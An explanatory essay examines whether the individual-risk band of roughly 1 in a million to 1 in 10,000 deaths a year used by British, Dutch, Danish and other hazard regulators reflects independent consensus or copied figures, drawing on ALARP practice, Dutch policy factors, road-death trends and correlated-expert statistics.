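# Do major-hazard regulators agree on how much individual risk is tolerable?

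## What an individual-risk band is and how regulators use one

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear stations and other sites where an accident could kill people outside the fence often express their safety criteria as a yearly chance of death for a member of the public. They commonly treat a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and do not normally ask anyone to spend more on reducing it. They commonly treat a risk above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable. The band is the range between these two figures. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook from the Delft University of Technology, puts the limits used in various fields within this range. People who describe the band as an international consensus usually name Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Hong Kong.

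TU Delft calculates that constant exposure to an extra risk of 1 in a million a year shortens an average life by about one day, and that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens it by 117 days.

Engineering alone cannot settle how much risk people should have to bear, so it matters whether these regimes agree. If several countries considered the question separately and arrived at the same figures, their agreement is some evidence of how much risk people will tolerate from a hazard they did not choose. Anyone setting a limit for a newer hazard, including advanced AI, could then start from those figures. If one country chose the figures and the others copied them, they reflect only one judgement. If the figures measure different things in different countries, the regimes may have little in common beyond the numbers themselves.

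### Individual risk and location-based risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given hazard kills one specified person. In its simplest form it is a product:

individual risk = yearly chance of the accident × chance of death if the accident happens

A real plant can fail in many ways, so analysts repeat the calculation for each one and add up the results, a procedure called quantitative risk analysis. They estimate how often a component or an operator fails, how much gas or radioactivity escapes, where the weather carries it, and what dose a person at a given spot would receive.

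Location-based risk is the yearly chance of death for a hypothetical person who stands unprotected at one spot all year. It describes the place rather than any actual person, so even an empty field has a location-based risk. Dutch regulators use this measure for industrial sites because it lets planners draw contours of equal risk on a map and decide what may be built inside them.

If engineers expect one large toxic release from a chemical store every 10,000 years, and the release would kill a person at a nearby house with probability 0.1, the location-based risk at the house is 1/10,000 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 a year. A resident who spends 70% of the time at home, and the rest out of reach of the gas, faces 0.7 times that risk, or 7 in a million a year.

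British practice falls between the two measures. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, usually calculates individual risk for a "hypothetical person" with a fixed pattern of exposure. For a nuclear site, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the examples of a child who never leaves the nearest dwelling and a person who stays at the point of highest dose for the whole of a release in the worst weather. One reason for using a hypothetical person is that an employer could otherwise lower each worker's calculated risk by rotating people through a dangerous job. However, the method overstates the risk to most neighbours. HSE's earlier guidance on reactors, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), acknowledges that the accident risk even to someone living quite near a station is "a great deal lower"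 once the analyst allows for people's real movements and for emergency measures.

The error in the accident frequency carries through to all of these figures. HSE warns its inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that this error may be a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error would put the true risk at the house in the example at the top edge of the band if the frequency was too low, or at the bottom edge if it was too high.

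### Same release, different numbers

The example also shows how much depends on the unit.

| What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|
| The release itself, per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of someone always at the house, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of the resident at home 70% of the time, per year | 7 in a million |
| Death of that resident over 70 years at the house | about 1 in 2,000 |
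| Death of that resident with three such stores nearby, per year | 21 in a million |

The top row has the same figure as the upper end of the band, but it is a frequency of accidents, not any individual's risk of death. The two are easy to confuse because HSE has used 1 in 10,000 a year for both. It is the highest risk of death the agency would tolerate for any member of the public from a single large plant. In the 1988 edition, it was also the tolerable frequency of a considerable accident anywhere in a whole programme of reactors. Divided equally among 20 reactors, that tolerable accident frequency is 1 in 200,000 a year for each.

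A lifetime risk is about 70 times the equivalent yearly risk. A yearly risk of 1 in a million therefore adds up to roughly 1 in 14,000 over a lifetime. American cancer regulation contains figures such as a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, which is about 1 in 70 million a year.

The band makes sense only as a limit on the risk that one regulated source may add. The British ceiling applies to each plant separately, so a household near three plants could carry three times the risk of a household near one even if every operator complied. The calculation also excludes natural hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, puts the average radiation dose in Britain at about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 99% of it from natural background and medical procedures. Under the standard model, in which harm rises in proportion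 to dose with no safe threshold, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The average dose therefore carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400 a year, which is above the top of the band, although the model is uncertain at such low doses.

Analysts also have to choose whose risk to quote and how to count different kinds of death. An average over the wrong population is useless. HSE's example was the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding, which doesn't show how dangerous the sport is for people who do it. On HSE's figures, the victim of a fatal accident loses about 35 years of life and the victim of a radiation-induced cancer about 15, so a regulator who counted lost years would treat the cancer death as 0.43 of an accidental death. For simplicity, HSE counted the two equally.

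### Societal risk and the FN curve

Individual risk does not measure how many people are exposed. TU Delft gives the example of a car whose technical faults carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death each year. A thousand such cars would cause about one death a century, and 10 million would cause 100 a year, though each driver's risk is the same in both cases.

Societal risk, unlike individual risk, depends on how many people an accident could kill. It measures how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen, and is usually shown as an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of such accidents against N.

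Suppose 500 people live in a hamlet where the location-based risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, as at the house. If the wind blows towards the hamlet one time in ten and the gas then kills everyone, 500 people die once in 100,000 years. If instead the gas always reaches the hamlet but is thin enough to kill only one person in ten, about 50 people die once in 10,000 years. Individual risk and the long-run average of 0.005 deaths a year are the same in both cases, so only the FN curve shows the difference.

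To judge such a curve, regulators draw a limit line across the graph, usually of the form C/N^α. C sets the height of the line, and α sets how steeply the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and the two versions of the hamlet do about equally well against the line. With α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and the version with 500 deaths does much worse. Choosing α means deciding how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, a decision that the individual-risk band doesn't involve.

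### Limits, targets and levels for no further action

A limit is a level of risk that a plant may not exceed. A target is a level that designers should aim for, but a plant that misses it may still operate. Regulators also need a level below which they stop asking for improvements. HSE's reactor guidance sets all three for members of the public. The maximum is 1 in 10,000 a year for any large plant, the benchmark for new nuclear stations is 1 in 100,000, and below 1 in a million it would be unreasonable to consider improvements that cost money. Two regulators who both quote "1 in a million" may therefore disagree about what is tolerable, if one refuses permission above that figure and the other uses it only as the level below which it stops asking for improvements.

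The distinction is hard to maintain even within one system. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses Basic Safety Levels, which new facilities should at least meet, and Basic Safety Objectives, beyond which its inspectors stop spending time on a safety case. For public exposure in normal operation, the Level is a legal limit of 1 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000 under the standard model. The Objective is 0.02 mSv, which ONR calculated from a risk of 1 in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that both companies and inspectors treat the Objectives as targets to meet, at considerable cost. Its complaint has some merit, because ONR says the Objectives reflect "modern standards and expectations", and few companies would read that as permission to fall short.

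### Tolerable, acceptable and ALARP

The British scheme divides risk into three regions, which HSE draws as a triangle that widens towards the top. In the intolerable region at the top, the regulator rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. The broadly acceptable region at the bottom covers risks comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life. Risks between these two regions are tolerable under certain conditions. HSE devised the scheme for reactors and later extended it to everything it regulates. ONR still places the tolerability of risk "at the heart" of its decision framework.

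HSE distinguishes between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, while still looking for ways to reduce it. Society can tolerate a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse.

The main condition for tolerating a risk is that the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Inspectors look first for established good practice, which is often enough to decide the matter without any calculation. Otherwise, the operator compares the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent. It may decline the precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to that harm, not because it is short of money.

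Suppose the owner of the chemical store could halve the frequency of the release. For the 500 people in the hamlet, assumed to be always at home, that would prevent 0.0025 deaths a year, or 0.05 over 20 years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, equivalent to assuming that an average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Before any discounting, the improvement is therefore worth £50,000. The owner would not have to spend £60,000 on it under an ordinary cost-benefit test, but would under the gross disproportion test. The law does not define "gross", but HSE's working guidance to inspectors is to multiply the benefit by at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, by at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable, and to use their judgement in between. Near that upper boundary, the owner would have to take a precaution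 that prevented the same number of deaths even if it cost £500,000.

The two ends of the band rest on different reasoning. The upper figure protects each individual from carrying too much risk, however great the benefit to everyone else. Below it, decisions depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits, with a deliberate tilt towards safety. HSE calls both figures guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", and it departs from them itself. When it advises planning authorities on new housing near chemical plants, HSE objects above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its ceiling for existing risks, because it reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with fixing a plant that already has neighbours. The risk to the house in the example would raise no question of closing the store, but a new estate proposed for the same spot would be right at the threshold for an objection.

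The operator's legal duty continues below the lower figure of 1 in a million. HSE does not usually press for improvements there, but a cheap and effective precaution remains compulsory. This is now in dispute for nuclear sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended that regulators treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary", and that a test of what is proportionate should replace gross disproportion. The law firm Burges Salmon welcomed the new test in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, describing it as substantively identical to one the firm had submitted.

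Ministers accepted the recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised that an expert panel would define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for the nuclear sector by June 2026, without reopening the framework, and that legislation would define "grossly disproportionate". Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the risk definitions were among the items more than 90 days late. ONR has consulted on new assessment principles, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. If the Taskforce's proposal becomes law, an operator's duty will be presumed to end at 1 in a million, which gives that figure a much larger role than HSE gave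 it.

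## The case that the shared band is a genuine consensus

To help Danish officials set criteria for building near chemical sites, a consultant compared the rules of seven other countries and regions in the winter of 2007–08. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) reports that European practice had "converged towards consensus" on a risk of death below 1 in a million a year for the general population. Cornwell and Meyer (1997) reached a similar view in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, after comparing the criteria of four governments and Venezuela's state oil company. They found 1 in a million "generally used as an upper limit of acceptable individual risk", although they doubted that universal criteria would ever exist.

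The Danish finding covers only places that use numerical limits. Germany prescribed distances based on standard accidents, without estimating how often those accidents happen, and Iceland also relied on fixed distances.

The case for a genuine consensus needs a reason why separate regulators would reach the same numbers, and the best one available is that they all began from the same facts about ordinary life:

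1. People in rich countries die in everyday accidents at similar rates, around 1 in 10,000 a year.
2. A regulator who lets a company impose a risk on its neighbours will hold that risk to a small fraction of the everyday rate.
3. Risk estimates are too rough for fine distinctions, so the fraction will be a power of ten, such as a tenth or a hundredth.
4. Regulators who have never consulted each other will therefore choose limits that are equal or close together.

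This argument doesn't depend on the countries having similar laws or politics. It also explains the band's width, since the top is roughly the everyday rate and the bottom is a hundredth of it.

### Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

The American engineer Chauncey Starr quantified the idea that people tolerate less risk when others impose it than when they choose it themselves. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), he argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and dangers by trial and error, so accident records should show what that balance is. Inferring acceptable risk from such records is known as the revealed preference approach.

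For each activity, Starr plotted deaths per person per hour of exposure against the average yearly benefit per person in dollars. He drew one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones, and the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher. He also concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that they use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. He based the second conclusion on activities such as driving, in which participation grew as the risk fell, until nearly everyone took part and the risk levelled off near the death rate from disease.

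Cornwell and Meyer call the factor of 1,000 "an important cornerstone" of later criteria. About 1 person in 100 dies each year in a rich country, mostly from disease. Dividing that rate by 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is in the middle of the band.

The factor of 1,000 is too unreliable to support such a calculation. When Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's own data in *Revealed Preferences*, they found only four points on the involuntary curve: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. They left it out and fitted new curves, in which involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. Curves with such different exponents cross, so the gap between them varies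 with the level of benefit.

Starr's classification of risks as voluntary or involuntary is also doubtful. Driving and flying make up half of his involuntary data points, yet Cornwell and Meyer give both as examples of voluntary risk. His estimates of benefits are no more certain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utilities.

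Starr himself did not propose a standard. When the biologist Joshua Lederberg criticised the paper in a newspaper column, Starr replied in a 1970 letter that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He described the analysis as approximate and exploratory.

Otway and Cohen accepted that people care a good deal about whether they can control or avoid a risk. That supports the claim that regulators will set limits for imposed risks below the everyday rate, but it gives them no basis for deciding how far below.

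### The Dutch policy factor

From 1985 onwards, a Dutch committee that advised the government on flood defences developed a formula for the size of the reduction. TU Delft gives it as:

individual risk < β × 1 in 10,000 a year

The policy factor β depends on how freely people take the risk and how much they benefit from it.

| Activity | Exposure | Benefit to the person | β | Resulting limit per year |
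|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | Voluntary | Direct | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | Voluntary | Direct | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | Neutral | Direct | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living with flood risk | Involuntary | Some | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory or a station selling liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | Involuntary | None | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

For a factory, the limit is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million a year, which is the Dutch limit for houses near hazardous sites. An engineer converts this into a limit on how often an accident may happen by dividing it by the chance that the accident kills the person. For the chemical store in the earlier example, that chance is 0.1 at the nearby house, so the limit is one release every 100,000 years, which the store exceeds tenfold. Dutch engineers later used the same rule when setting flood standards,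 with a factor of 0.1 in place of 0.01.

The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is the yearly risk of death in traffic for young men, the group in most danger on the roads. In *Risk is of all Time*, the Dutch risk researcher Ben Ale (2005) also relates the industrial limit to road deaths. One in a million was about 1% of a person's chance of dying on the road in the mid-1980s, and it became the most that industrial accidents could add to anyone's risk of death. Most neighbours face less added risk than this, because the limit is on location-based risk and few people are always at home.

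This is the clearest version of the common-baseline argument, but the factors look chosen to match limits that already existed. Accident statistics can show that young men run a risk of 1 in 10,000 on the roads, but not that a factory should be allowed a hundredth of that risk rather than a thirtieth. The committee also used β in a formula for societal risk, where a value of 0.03 reproduces the Dutch FN limit for chemical plants. Using the 0.01 that reproduces the individual limit would make the FN line nine times stricter. If β measured what the Dutch public thinks of chemical plants, the same value should fit both limits.

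The table also reduces people's attitudes to two considerations, voluntariness and benefit. Ale lists ten that researchers commonly cite, including the potential for catastrophe, the novelty of the technology and a lack of confidence. Ale concludes that no single set of criteria can be expected to suit every activity.

Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, argues instead that the strictness of the Dutch limits originally came from weighing the benefits of lower risk against the costs, most of which fell on the state. If so, officials may have used the comparison with traffic mainly to explain a figure they had chosen for other reasons. Jongejan also notes that Dutch politics depends heavily on agreement between coalition parties and interest groups, and takes this as circumstantial evidence that the limits were a reasonable use of public money. The figure could therefore still reflect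 a real public judgement, even if nobody derived it from road deaths.

### The safest people in Denmark

The Danish review also contains a derivation that does not involve roads. It starts from the principle that everyone is entitled to the same protection, so it takes as its baseline the people with the lowest risk of death. In Denmark these were girls aged 6 to 12, whose death rate from all causes was slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year. An extra risk of 1 in a million a year is about 1% of that, which the review described as "sufficiently low". For everyone else, the same extra risk is a smaller percentage increase.

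This argument is better than the one from traffic because it doesn't assume that people have accepted the risk of driving. But the number already existed when the argument was made. The review says Denmark had until then referred to foreign studies for its individual-risk criteria, and the consultant had just finished comparing the Dutch, Flemish and British limits.

The everyday rate now has three different meanings. *Setting Multinational Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2013) says that HSE equated its upper limit of 1 in 10,000 with the average Briton's yearly risk of dying in traffic. The Dutch formula uses the traffic risk of young men, and the Danish review uses all deaths among young girls. Believers in the consensus can reasonably say that three routes to the same figure are better than one, but a regulator who already has a figure in mind can choose among many baselines. If the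 Danes had taken 1% of the death rate for the whole population, which is about 1 in 100 a year, their result would have been 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one they reached.

Regulators' habit of choosing powers of ten also makes agreement weaker evidence of consensus. Two regulators who each picked at random from 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million would match a third of the time without sharing any view about risk.

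### Similar land use under different laws

Better evidence comes from the effects of the rules. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared Britain and the Netherlands, which both use quantitative risk analysis and numerical criteria but have very different legal traditions. He warned that numerically identical criteria "do not necessarily mean the same thing" in the two countries, but found that the resulting land use and levels of risk were "very similar", which he called surprising.

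If two governments with different laws leave similar distances between houses and chemical plants, their publics may well expect similar levels of safety. Matching figures in policy documents are weaker evidence of this, since a government can publish a number and ignore it.

Ale's finding has other explanations. The two countries' planning rules were closer than their headline limits. According to the Danish review, HSE advised against housing if more than 25 people would face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year, or more than 75 people a risk above 1 in a million. For a large estate, the British threshold was therefore the same as the Dutch limit. The methods also had a common history. According to Ale's account of Dutch policy, the authority for the industrial area around Rotterdam modelled its first large risk study on a British study of the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Both countries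 are also rich and crowded, with a lot of industry close to homes. The comparison shows that they reached similar results, but not whether the cause was a shared judgement about risk, shared methods or similar geography, and it covers only two countries.

### What happened when the roads became safer

The common-baseline argument is easy to test. If regulators derive their limits from traffic deaths, the limits should fall when the roads get safer.

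Around 1990, when HSE was settling its figures, more than 5,000 people a year died on the roads of Great Britain. The final official count for 2025, as TRL (2026), a transport research company, reported, was 1,538. For the Netherlands, Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025* gives 759 deaths in 2025, and its yearly series adds up to 1,166 for 2000. Dividing by the population at the time gives these approximate rates:

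| | Road deaths | Average risk per year | A hundredth of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, around 1990 | over 5,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Great Britain, 2025 | 1,538 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 1,166 | 7 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Netherlands, 2025 | 759 | 4.2 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |

The average risk of dying in traffic in Britain has fallen by about three-quarters, so a ceiling equal to it would now be about 1 in 44,000 a year, not 1 in 10,000. The Dutch limit, if set at 1% of the average traffic risk, would be less than half its present level. Yet neither limit has changed. HSE repeated its figures in 2001, and the Dutch government put 1 in a million into a statutory order in 2004.

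Ale's version of the Dutch figure refers to the chance of dying on the road in general, which has certainly changed. TU Delft puts the national average at 4 in 100,000, but still lists the traffic risk for young men as 1 in 10,000. One could defend the Dutch figure by using young men as the reference group, but that isn't the comparison Ale makes.

The premise that rich countries have similar death rates has also become less helpful, though it is still roughly true. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* gives 20 road deaths per million people in Sweden and 23 in Denmark, and the Council of the EU puts the EU average at 45 in 2024. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, a rate above about 32 per million becomes 1 in 10,000, and a rate below that becomes 1 in 100,000. Britain, Sweden and Denmark are now below this threshold, and the Netherlands, at 42 per million in 2025,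 is above it. Regulators who followed the recipe today with their own country's road deaths could therefore set limits ten times apart, even though the British and Dutch rates differ by less than a factor of two. The Dutch limit might even depend on which count the regulator used. For 2024, the Council gives 32 per million, almost exactly at the threshold, while the Statistics Netherlands count works out at about 38.

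The premise was never meant to apply outside rich countries. Baybutt, a consultant who advises multinational companies on risk criteria, says that people in different nations accept different levels of risk and poorer communities more readily accept industrial risks in return for the benefits.

Road deaths may also never have measured what people accept. The road-safety researcher Claes Tingvall, in *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, argues that road users are mostly passive victims of whatever safety measures others have provided. He calculates that roads would have to be 100 to 1,000 times safer to meet the level of acceptable risk used in other settings. If he is right, the Dutch formula treats a failure of public policy as a public preference.

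Cost is probably part of the reason the limits stayed where they were, because a stricter limit would put existing plants and houses in breach. The Dutch government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production, which ended the regular transport of chlorine by rail in 2006. Loosening a limit is politically hard. A former senior official told Jongejan that politicians had thought it unfeasible to adopt a societal-risk criterion weaker than the one already in place for LPG stations. Road deaths may have helped to justify the figures when regulators adopted them, but they don't explain why regulators still use the same ones.

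### The value of a limit that stays put

Defenders of the band can answer that a limit should not follow the accident statistics. Houses and chemical plants last for decades, and a planner who approves a housing estate needs to know that the permitted risk won't change before people move in. A limit tied to traffic accidents would also change how much protection people near a plant get, for reasons unrelated to the plant.

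Tying the industrial limit to traffic risk could produce odd results, as recent Dutch figures show. Road deaths rose by 84 in 2025, or about an eighth, with a particular rise among male cyclists aged 70 and over. In the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister added that the national road-safety institute expects casualties to keep rising until 2040. If the industrial limit were 1% of the traffic risk, the increase in road deaths would have allowed chemical companies to impose about an eighth more risk on their neighbours.

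Risk can also fall while the limit stays the same. Baybutt recommends that multinational companies use the same upper limit everywhere and rely on ALARP to reduce the actual risk over time, as far as is feasible at each site. On this view, the limit only has to rule out the worst cases, and it need not be lowered each time society becomes safer.

This argument works better for Britain than for the Netherlands. The Dutch have a similar principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable, but Jongejan found that plant owners and local authorities were reluctant to reduce risk below the legal limits. When a plant reduced its risk, the authority often allowed new buildings closer to it, which used up the improvement. The Dutch limit therefore largely determines how much risk people live with, so it matters more whether that limit is right.

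Stability is a good reason to keep an existing limit. But it would be an equally good reason to keep 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 5 million if regulators had started there, so it can't explain why several countries started with the same figure.

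## The case that the shared band was copied

Regulators may share the band because they copied it. On this view, one or two regulators chose the figures and the rest adopted them, so a list of countries that use them mostly shows which regulators had read the others' documents.

The landslide researchers Strouth and McDougall, who have advised local governments in western Canada, report that authorities tend to set thresholds by matching those used in other places, for other hazards or in other industries. The usual landslide thresholds, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, are both within the band. Strouth and McDougall also trace these figures to a comparison with everyday risks, as with the Dutch and Danish figures. Both accounts could be true, because one regulator may have reasoned from everyday risks and others copied the answer.

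### Why regulators borrow

Officials have to justify a risk limit to developers, residents and perhaps a judge, which is easier when they can point to the regulator who used the same number first.

In its draft *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), put out for consultation in March, Ireland's Health and Safety Authority bases its limit on societal risk on a British criterion. HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The Irish agency says it uses this criterion because it "has gained international acceptance". Once in 5,000 years is 200 chances in a million a year, and 200 × 50 = 10,000. Although the British criterion applies to single accidents, the Irish agency uses this figure as its ceiling on expected deaths per million years from all the accidents a site could cause. Above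 that ceiling, it would always advise planners to refuse permission.

Fear of liability adds to the appeal of precedent. The District of North Vancouver, a Canadian municipality with a landslide problem, had no risk criteria of its own, so from 2005 its staff used those of Hong Kong, Australia and the UK. When the council was considering whether to make such criteria official, its public safety manager advised that a council's good-faith policy decisions generally escape liability, whereas ad hoc decisions by staff do not (Dercole, 2009, *Natural Hazards Risk Tolerance Criteria*). She also expected the criteria to make future policies more "defensible". The legal protection comes from the council's vote, regardless of where the number originated, but councillors who must vote for some number have an obvious reason to prefer one that other governments already use.

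A jurisdiction can also copy the figures from a neighbour that borrowed them. The Village of Lions Bay (2022), also in British Columbia, planned to follow North Vancouver's model and noted that the District of Squamish would soon adopt it too. The three would not be independent judgements, because they would all rely on the same borrowed figures.

### How the numbers travel

Consultants probably spread the band between countries, because a government that wants to know what is normal hires someone who has done the same work elsewhere. Lloyd's Register (2019) wrote guidance for Norway's civil protection directorate on calculating risk contours, and Bulgaria's environment ministry hosts an English version on its website.

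A consultant's review can also make agreement look wider than it is. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's comparison, written by a consultant, reported a European consensus on societal risk as well as on individual risk. The reported consensus was the Dutch limit, which was one accident in 1,000 years for a single death and fell a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in the death toll. Of the seven countries and regions in the review, only the Netherlands and Flanders had a numerical limit of this kind, and the Flemish limit was ten times looser for accidents with ten or more deaths. The consultant recommended the Dutch limit to Denmark, and a later reviewer could have listed Denmark as further support for the consensus.

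Software and manuals spread limits less directly. Dutch law requires companies to calculate a site's risk with one program, SAFETI-NL, and its manual, according to *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*. Officials then compare the result with a separate legal limit. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency says the Dutch consider it more important that results are comparable than that they are correct in absolute terms. In practice, the Dutch limit is therefore 1 in a million as calculated with SAFETI-NL. The Danish consultant pointed out that a numerical criterion works only if analysts calculate risk under the same conditions as the people who set it. A country that adopts another's method therefore has a sound technical reason to adopt its limit as well.

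People who need a risk criterion can find the same figures in international guides and standards. The Australian Geomechanics Society's landslide guideline (2007) has a table of other bodies' criteria, including Hong Kong's and Iceland's, with a note on HSE's. ISO's specification for liquefied natural gas plants (2022) has a section on ALARP, a British term.

A published criterion can also be applied to hazards it was not written for. The American standard NFPA 59A rules out homes near a gas plant where individual risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year, shopping centres above 1 in a million, and schools and hospitals above 3 in 10 million. The standard covers stationary plants, but ETS LLC's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2019) used its criteria as a reference for trains carrying the gas.

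Multinational companies may also spread risk criteria between countries. A company with plants in ten countries has good reason to follow Baybutt's advice and use one criterion for all of them, even where there is no official limit. If one of those governments later wants a limit, the company's engineers can show that their plant already meets 1 in a million, and officials know that adopting that figure will cause little trouble. This route is plausible, but it is the least well documented of these.

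### What borrowers leave behind

Regulators don't copy everything. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) uses policy documents and about twenty interviews to examine why, in Britain, ideas about acceptable risk had taken hold in workplace safety but much less in food safety. It draws on a standard account in which organisations grow alike because someone compels them to, because their staff share beliefs about good practice, or because they imitate others.

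Compulsion mattered much less than the two voluntary causes. The shared beliefs included a commitment to proportionate rules and a wish to deflect blame. The band fits this pattern, because European law requires governments to keep "appropriate distances" between hazardous sites and homes but lets them decide what level of risk is appropriate. The law therefore can't explain why several of them chose 1 in a million.

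Britain's food regulators copied only part of HSE's approach. An official report had recommended HSE as the model for the Food Standards Agency, which the government created in 2000. But ministers kept the rule, dating from 1872, that food must not be "injurious to health", with no allowance for the cost of making it safer. Local food inspectors did adopt the workplace system for deciding which premises to visit first. Demeritt and colleagues attribute the difference between food and workplace rules partly to politics, because unions and employers could bargain over workplace risk on behalf of their members, while nobody had the standing to accept a risk for all consumers.

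This complicates the case for copying, because it shows that a regulator can study another's approach and reject part of it. Adopting a foreign number is therefore some evidence that the number suited the adopter. However, the food regulators' reasons concerned law and interest groups, not the amount of risk people would tolerate. A number is also probably easier to borrow than a legal principle, since a regulator can often adopt one in guidance without a change in the law.

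### How much evidence five matching regimes provide

Statisticians can estimate how much copying weakens the evidence. Suppose that there is a right answer to how much risk people will tolerate, and that each regime's figure is an estimate of it with some error. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the average of n estimates has an error variance n times smaller than that of one estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n regimes are then worth only as much as this smaller number of independent ones:

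effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this result for expert advice in general. For five regimes with r = 0.8, it gives 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of regimes | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

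Adding more regimes soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.8 the maximum is 1.25, even if every country adopts the band.

Nobody has measured r for risk regulators, and doing so would be hard because each has published only a few figures. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, list correlations from other fields: 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They attribute such agreement to shared data and similar training, which safety engineers also have. A value of 0.8 is therefore reasonable, but only as an illustration. The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, and their opinions can also correlate because they are all partly right.

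The formula also treats every pair of regimes alike, which is unrealistic if a few regimes worked out their own figures and the rest copied them. If three countries copied Britain or the Netherlands, the five countries represent two independent judgements, or only one if the Dutch also took their figure from Britain. Most of the evidence for a consensus therefore depends on whether Britain and the Netherlands were independent, and finding more countries that use the band would add little.

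If one regulator derived the original figure well, it would still be sound after twenty others copied it, but the copying would add no evidence for it.

### Agreement by rounding

The preference for powers of ten can also produce matches by chance. If two regulators each picked at random from the five powers of ten between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, they would pick the same one a fifth of the time.

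Chance matches are even easier to find in a long list of regulators. If five regulators each picked at random from five values, the chance that at least two would match is 96%, so a reviewer who reports the matches and explains away the exceptions will nearly always have something to report. But all five would agree only once in 625 times, so if all five really do agree, rounding can't be the whole explanation.

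Rounding also makes copying harder to detect, because two regulators who both use 1 in a million may have chosen it independently. A less rounded figure is stronger evidence of copying when two regulators share it. Iceland allows 3 in 100,000 a year for houses exposed to avalanches and landslides, and a second country with that limit would very probably have got it from Iceland. Similarly, the combination of 50 deaths and 5,000 years would show that the Irish criterion came from Britain even if the Irish agency had not named its source.

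### Does scrutiny make a borrowed number more credible?

Defenders of the consensus can reply that a regulator may have examined a number properly before copying it. In North Vancouver, eight resident volunteers heard from specialists in hazards, risk models, finance and law. They held an open house and a public meeting, and ran an online survey. According to the District of North Vancouver's *Risk tolerance* page, the volunteers then recommended the criteria used in Australia, Hong Kong and the UK "after much discussion and deliberation". The council asked staff to study the practical implications before it would adopt the criteria.

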